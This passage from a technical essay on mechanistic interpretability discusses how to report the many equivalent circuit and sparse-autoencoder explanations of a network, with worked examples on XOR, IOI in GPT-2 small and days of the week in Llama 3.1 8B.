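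Dead features trivially pass the first two checks because their activation is always zero, but they can fail the third. Forcing a dead feature on adds a direction that its SAE never used for any test input, and the other dictionary may be unable to represent it. Any resulting change in the output is evidence about that direction, but not about how the network handled the inputs. It is therefore best to remove dead features and merge duplicates before comparing two counts.

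## Report what the equivalent explanations share

Several explanations may pass every test. In a single XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, and two candidate algorithms fitted the network in another 159 ways. In total, the network had 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

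Describing the whole class of equivalent explanations, including what they share and where they differ, is more useful than listing them all or printing only one. A full list would be too long to read, and a single entry would suggest that there were no others. Sun and Toneva likewise compare families of circuits instead of single ones.

### Seven fields

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Standard of agreement | The inputs, the interventions (with replacement values), the measure and the tolerance |
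| Symmetries removed | Changes of axes, order, scale or labels that count as notation |
| Search for rivals | The methods, the number of runs, what changed between runs, and how many different explanations turned up |
| Shared | Statements true of every explanation found |
| Varying | Parts, algorithms or axes that differ between them |
| Remaining disagreements | Predictions outside the standard on which they differ |
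| Not tested | Inputs, interventions and kinds of explanation left out |

The number of rival explanations found is only a lower limit on how many equivalent explanations exist, and readers can conclude little from "none found" unless the researcher also describes the search. Researchers should take particular care in reporting where the explanations still disagree, because testing any of these disagreements could show that some of the explanations are not equivalent.

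The closest precedent is a set of disclosure rules in Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026). Under these rules, an abstract should state whether a claim is causal and name the strategy meant to identify the cause. Researchers should also number their assumptions and, for each main one, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. Applying the rules to Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit gives three assumptions: that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that the interventions don't activate parallel pathways, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. Searching for rival explanations tests the first assumption directly.

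None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined closely had a section on such assumptions. They report the same result for a sample of 30 papers, but their coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't show a section of the main text. The ten papers are therefore the better evidence, although Lin and Liu chose them deliberately and don't claim that they represent the field. Such sections could become boilerplate, as Lin and Liu accept, but a count of rival explanations is harder to fake with a stock phrase.

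The standard should specify whether it covers a list of inputs or a whole region around them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to that of a small image network for every input within a given distance of some test images. Of the circuits found by ordinary sampling, only 9.5% to 46.5% met this condition, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits all met it and were only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13 for handwritten digits. But the search took ten minutes instead of a third of a second, and current verification software can't handle the largest models. For a language model, a test on 500 prompts normally supports a claim about those prompts only, not the region around them.

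### State what is fixed in a graph or a set of features

For causal graphs, the essential graph already separates the arrows that every member shares from those whose direction is open, but it helps to add any restrictions on how the open arrows can combine. For example, X — Y — Z leaves two directions open, but the class contains three graphs rather than four because the arrows can't both point at Y. Two of the three graphs have an arrow from Y to X, but this doesn't make that arrow two-thirds likely, because the evidence doesn't show that the three graphs are equally probable.

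Equivalent explanations of features often share a span and a shape within it. A report should give the overlap between the spans alongside the overlap expected by chance, and describe the shape in a way that doesn't depend on the axes, such as by the distances between points. If the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are 1.56 apart, and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. Rotating or reflecting the circle doesn't change these distances. They also distinguish a ring from a line, on which Monday and Sunday would be the furthest apart instead of neighbours.

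Circuits need more explanation, because the obvious summary, a list of the parts they all contain, can leave out most of what they share.

### Why the intersection can mislead

Suppose a network can do a task with parts a and b, with a and c, or with d alone, and every other set of parts that works includes one of these three sets. No part is in all three, so a report of only the shared parts would be empty.

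Yet each of the three sets contains a or d, and each contains b, c or d. Removing either {a,d} or {b,c,d} therefore breaks the behaviour, because it damages every set. Removing only part of either group is not enough. If only a is removed, d still works, and if only d is removed, a and b still work.

The breaking sets can be found by choosing one part from each sufficient set in every possible way and discarding any choice that contains a smaller one. Every choice must include d and either a or both b and c, so the breaking sets are {a,d} and {b,c,d}. Applying the same procedure to these two sets gives {d}, {a,b} and {a,c} again. Hadad and colleagues, who call breaking sets "blocking-sets", prove a version of this duality for the smallest sets. They show that the smallest set of parts that includes something from every breaking set is a smallest working circuit, and that the same holds with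 breaking sets and working circuits swapped.

The duality gives a lower limit on circuit size even when only some breaking sets are known, because every working circuit must include at least one part from each. Hadad and colleagues searched for breaking sets of up to three parts in their image networks. Some of the circuits they had found were exactly the size of the resulting lower limit, so no smaller circuit could have met their standard.

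Inclusion frequencies can be as misleading as the intersection. In the example, a is in two of the three sufficient sets and d is in only one. But d is in both breaking sets, so removing only a, the most common part, would leave the behaviour intact.

Even if every two explanations share a part, they may not all share the same part. For example, the sets {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c} overlap in pairs, but no part is in all three, so breaking them all requires removing two parts. For nine of the two-step questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, all ones on which the model was more confident, any two subsets of neurons that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. This doesn't imply that one neuron was in all the subsets.

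Sometimes a simple rule is better than any list of sets. In the same study's experiment on capital cities, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal subsets that produced at least half the full group's effect. But a subset's effect was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects, so twelve numbers, one per neuron, summarise the results. A subset qualifies if its numbers add up to at least half the total. For the two-step questions, subsets had only about four fifths of the effect that addition predicts, so this kind of rule would be less accurate.

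### When adding parts does harm

The duality assumes monotonicity, meaning that adding parts to a working circuit never stops it working. Under this assumption, removing parts breaks the full network exactly when it takes at least one part from every sufficient set. If one sufficient set stays whole, the other remaining parts can't stop it working.

Without the assumption, a removal that damages every minimal sufficient set must still break the network, because no sufficient set remains intact. But a removal can also break the network while leaving a sufficient set intact.

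This happens in the four-neuron XOR network, whose minimal sufficient sets are {h₁,h₂} and {h₃,h₄}. Removing h₄ alone breaks the network, even though h₁ and h₂ are both still there. So {h₄} is a breaking set for the full network but not for the circuit {h₁,h₂}.

Hadad and colleagues give conditions that guarantee monotonicity. The circuit must match the network across a region of inputs, whatever values the other parts take within a range that includes their values on those inputs and every mixture of them. A newly added part can then only take a value for which the circuit already matches the network. This standard is much stricter, and neither pair in the XOR network meets it. For instance, if h₃ and h₄ take their values from the input 0,1 while h₁ and h₂ process 0,0, the sum is 1 and the output is wrong. Only the full set of four neurons passes, so the standard gives a unique explanation,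 but one that explains very little.

Extra parts also seem to reduce accuracy in GPT-2 small. When Chen and colleagues removed the three core IOI edges, the full model became less accurate than the much smaller sheaves. The sheaves that are accurate on one name order at a time show this more clearly. They use none of the core edges, so the full model without those edges still contains everything in them. That model scored 31.2% on the mixed prompts. If half of those prompts were in each order, it can't score above 62.4% on either one, which is worse than the smaller sheaves.

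Researchers should therefore state whether a breaking set breaks the full model, the circuits they found, or both.

### What twenty runs can establish

Shared parts and inclusion frequencies usually come from a limited number of searches. If a search includes an edge with probability p, the edge appears in all of 20 independent runs with probability p²⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.86. An edge that appears in 20 out of 20 runs may therefore still be absent from up to about 14% of runs, at 95% confidence. For n runs, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so reducing it to 5% takes 59 runs.

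This calculation applies to an edge chosen in advance, but researchers normally search the whole graph for edges that appeared in every run. If 1,000 edges each had an 80% chance of inclusion, about 12 of them would appear in all 20 runs by luck. To cover all 32,500 edges in the GPT-2 graph, the limit has to rise from 14% to about 49%. An edge found in all 20 runs is therefore common, but may be far from universal.

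The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. It therefore applies to Chen and colleagues' ordinary reruns, which used separate random starts, but not to the series with an overlap penalty, in which each search depends on earlier results.

More importantly, the limit describes the search procedure, not the class of explanations. If a search of the XOR network always tries the neurons in the same order, h₃ and h₄ could have an inclusion frequency of 100% over a million runs, even though h₁ and h₂ work equally well.

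### A completed report for IOI

Chen and colleagues' results are enough to fill in most of the format for IOI.

| Field | IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Standard of agreement | On prompts that the full model gets right, the sheaf must give the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one. Everything outside the sheaf is zero. Pass mark: 80% |
| Symmetries removed | None needed, because switching off a whole edge has the same effect whatever axes describe it |
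| Search for rivals | 20 runs from random starts and 20 with an overlap penalty, plus searches that could not use the three core edges |
| Shared | 20 edges appear in every ordinary run and 11 in every penalised run. In the full model, removing any two of the three core edges reduces accuracy to about 31%, while removing any one leaves at least 99.8% |
| Varying | More than 900 other edges in an average sheaf |
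| Remaining disagreements | Probabilities of words other than the two names, and the effect of removing edges that belong to only one sheaf |
| Not tested | Prompts that the model gets wrong, and whether each sheaf can do the task while the rest of the network is running |

Readers can't tell useful edges from padding unless a report states its pass mark. Chen and colleagues use a mark of 80% to judge whether a search without the core edges succeeded. At that mark, the three-edge sheaf belongs to the class, with an accuracy of 86.7%, and all 20 penalised sheaves count as padded versions of it because they contain its edges. At a mark of 95%, the three-edge sheaf fails, so some of the other edges must matter.

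The results for the core edges suggest that every circuit for mixed IOI prompts contains at least two of the three. This would follow if adding parts never did harm, because a circuit that lacked two of them would be part of a larger network that fails. Consistent with this, the searches that could not use the core found no sheaf above 80%. But adding parts sometimes does harm in this model, so the claim is a conjecture about circuits, although it correctly summarises the removals from the full model.

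Circuits from ACDC and Edge Pruning belong in separate reports, because those methods fill in the missing edges with values from other inputs or averages. Combining them with the sheaves would mix two standards, and the list of shared edges might then be shorter only because the standard changed.

Other tasks also have a small core of shared edges. Across the nine benchmarks that Chen and colleagues tested, between 17 and 50 edges appeared in all 20 ordinary runs. IOI had 20 such edges, near the bottom of that range.

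### A completed report for days of the week

The second example uses the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Their settings allow up to 30 combinations.

| Field | Days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Standard of agreement | Residual stream at layer 19, on prompts that vary mainly in the day. The SAE must explain more than 85% of the variance in the model's activations |
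| Symmetries removed | Rotation of the residual stream, order and scale of the features, starting day, and direction around the ring |
| Search for rivals | Five types of SAE, dictionaries 8 and 16 times as long as the activation vectors, and 64, 128 or 256 active features |
| Shared | The days lie in order around a closed loop, and different features respond to different days |
| Varying | The number of features for the loop, their directions, and where one feature gives way to the next |
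| Remaining disagreements | The effect of raising or removing a single feature, and which feature is most active between two days |
| Not tested | Whether the model needs this part of the activation space, and whether the same edit through different SAEs has the same effect |

The ring is a good candidate for an invariant because an SAE that reconstructs the days accurately can't distort it much. If every reconstruction is within distance e of the original activation, the distance between two days changes by at most 2e. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.70 closer together than days two steps apart, so they remain closer if e is below about 0.17.

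An SAE that explains 85% of the variance could still miss much of what distinguishes the days of the week, because that score is an average over all the text used to evaluate the SAE. The report should therefore include each SAE's reconstruction error on the days themselves.

The boundaries between features depend on the type of SAE. Bhalla and colleagues coloured points in the space around the ring by the most active feature at each point. TopK SAEs tended to divide the space by angle, whereas ReLU SAEs divided it with something closer to flat cuts. These patterns come from the design of the SAEs, so neither is good evidence of where the model separates Tuesday from Wednesday.

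Bhalla and colleagues also compared several ways to recover the ring from three features for days. Projecting the original activations onto the span of the features' directions worked best. Using only the features' contributions to the reconstruction, or using their activation values as coordinates, was less faithful. This result is a good reason to report the group's span as well as its members. However, they used labelled examples to choose the three features, which is easier than finding the group without knowing the concept.

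Bhalla and colleagues moved whole activations along the path from one day to the next, and the model's output changed smoothly, which is separate evidence for the ring. Increasing a single SAE feature could instead push an activation off the ring, and they suggest this is why steering with single features often works poorly.

### Choose one member to work with

People still need to pick one explanation for diagrams, code and experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the choice needn't be arbitrary. They start from a case where two research groups published inconsistent explanations of the same model on the same task, both apparently valid. They then look for virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true, and rank simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary as the most important.

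An explanation is hard to vary if small changes make it worse. Formally, it is a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. A sheaf with hundreds of replaceable edges does badly by this criterion, because one could drop many of them and lose almost nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a similar worry about SAEs, since researchers can enlarge a dictionary or allow more active features without a clear justification.

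An explanation's simplicity can be measured by the number of entities, the length of its description in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates that description. These measures can rank explanations differently, and even a simple count depends on what counts as one operation. If "and", "or" and "not" each count as one, the not-both formula for XOR uses four operations and the one-alone formula uses five. If "and not" also counts as one, both use three. The four-neuron network runs both computations, so choosing only the shorter formula would leave out one of them.

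The amount of data can also change which explanation is preferable. Specifying 987 of 32,500 edges takes about 6,400 bits, while specifying three takes about 42. But the three-edge sheaf is wrong on 13.3% of the IOI prompts, and recording which ones takes about 0.57 bits per prompt. An average ordinary sheaf is 99.95% accurate, so recording its errors takes less than 0.01 bits per prompt. The three-edge sheaf gives the shorter total description for up to about 11,000 prompts, and the larger sheaf does for more than that. Neither choice shows which edges the intact model relies on.

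Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most positive about compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a minimum for the model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed minimum, a shorter proof or both. This makes the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity explicit, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between equivalent explanations, because it didn't single one out in their experiments. They also ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. Their doubt seems right when the candidates are nearly the same size. Simplicity is a better reason for removing parts that make no difference under any test. If another reasonable measure of simplicity would favour a different explanation, researchers should say that they chose theirs for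 convenience.

### Whether understanding needs a unique explanation

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that it is good enough to choose an explanation for convenience, as long as it allows prediction and control. The opposing view is that understanding requires a single answer. Méloux and colleagues support it with psychological research, which finds that people prefer one coherent account and feel that a question is unresolved when accounts are incompatible. This preference may explain why researchers expect a unique mechanism, but it is not evidence that one exists.

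A better argument is that someone who can't choose between conflicting explanations of the same neurons under the same alignment map doesn't know how those neurons work, even if they can predict the output correctly.

The argument doesn't apply to explanations of different parts of a network. For example, we would understand the four-neuron XOR network less well if we insisted on one formula for it. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. Neither XOR formula would meet this criterion alone, because each leaves out two active neurons, but a description that includes both formulas could.

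They also raise the possibility that a unique explanation is unattainable, and compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different quantities but give the same predictions. The comparison is limited because a standard transformation converts one formulation into the other in ordinary cases, which makes them more like two notations than like the two XOR formulas. It still shows that people can understand a system without a single preferred account, since physicists learn both formulations and how to convert between them.

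A network and a stated standard determine a unique class of explanations, even if they don't determine a single member of it. Understanding the class means knowing what its members share, how to convert between those that differ only in notation, and which of the others describe separate mechanisms. This is a compromise that meets the reasonable part of the demand for uniqueness. In practice, though, researchers have only the explanations their searches found, which may not be the whole class.

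### Which uses tolerate an arbitrary choice

One good example is enough to show that a network contains at least one mechanism of some kind, but a claim about every mechanism requires examining the whole class of equivalent explanations or finding an invariant that covers it. Most practical uses involve one of these two kinds of claim.

An edit may need only one of the equivalent explanations or all of them, depending on its purpose. To steer an output, an engineer can use any member whose interventions work reliably on the relevant inputs. To remove a behaviour, the engineer has to disable every sufficient set. If these are {a,b}, {a,c} and {d}, deleting a and b leaves d, which can still produce the behaviour. Deleting a breaking set such as {a,d} disables all three. The engineer should still test the removal on the full model, because unknown members may remain and extra parts can do harm.

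A monitor can often rely on any one of the equivalent explanations, provided that the part it reads is active whenever the behaviour occurs. A monitor that reads d will work if the network always computes d, even if the output doesn't depend on it, but will miss cases in which the network uses a and b without computing d. Since different prompts can rely on different parts, the monitor needs testing on each kind of prompt, and again after any further training. Reading at least one part from every known sufficient set, such as both a and d, gives some protection against choosing the wrong explanation.

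Safety claims vary most in how many of the equivalent explanations an auditor must consider. One is enough to show that a model can carry out a dangerous computation, if the mechanism it describes demonstrably does so in the intact model, but an auditor can't certify that the model has no such mechanism from one representative explanation, however simple or accurate. Even if 20 independent searches all fail to find the mechanism, the same search might still find it in up to 14% of runs, and a different search might find it every time.
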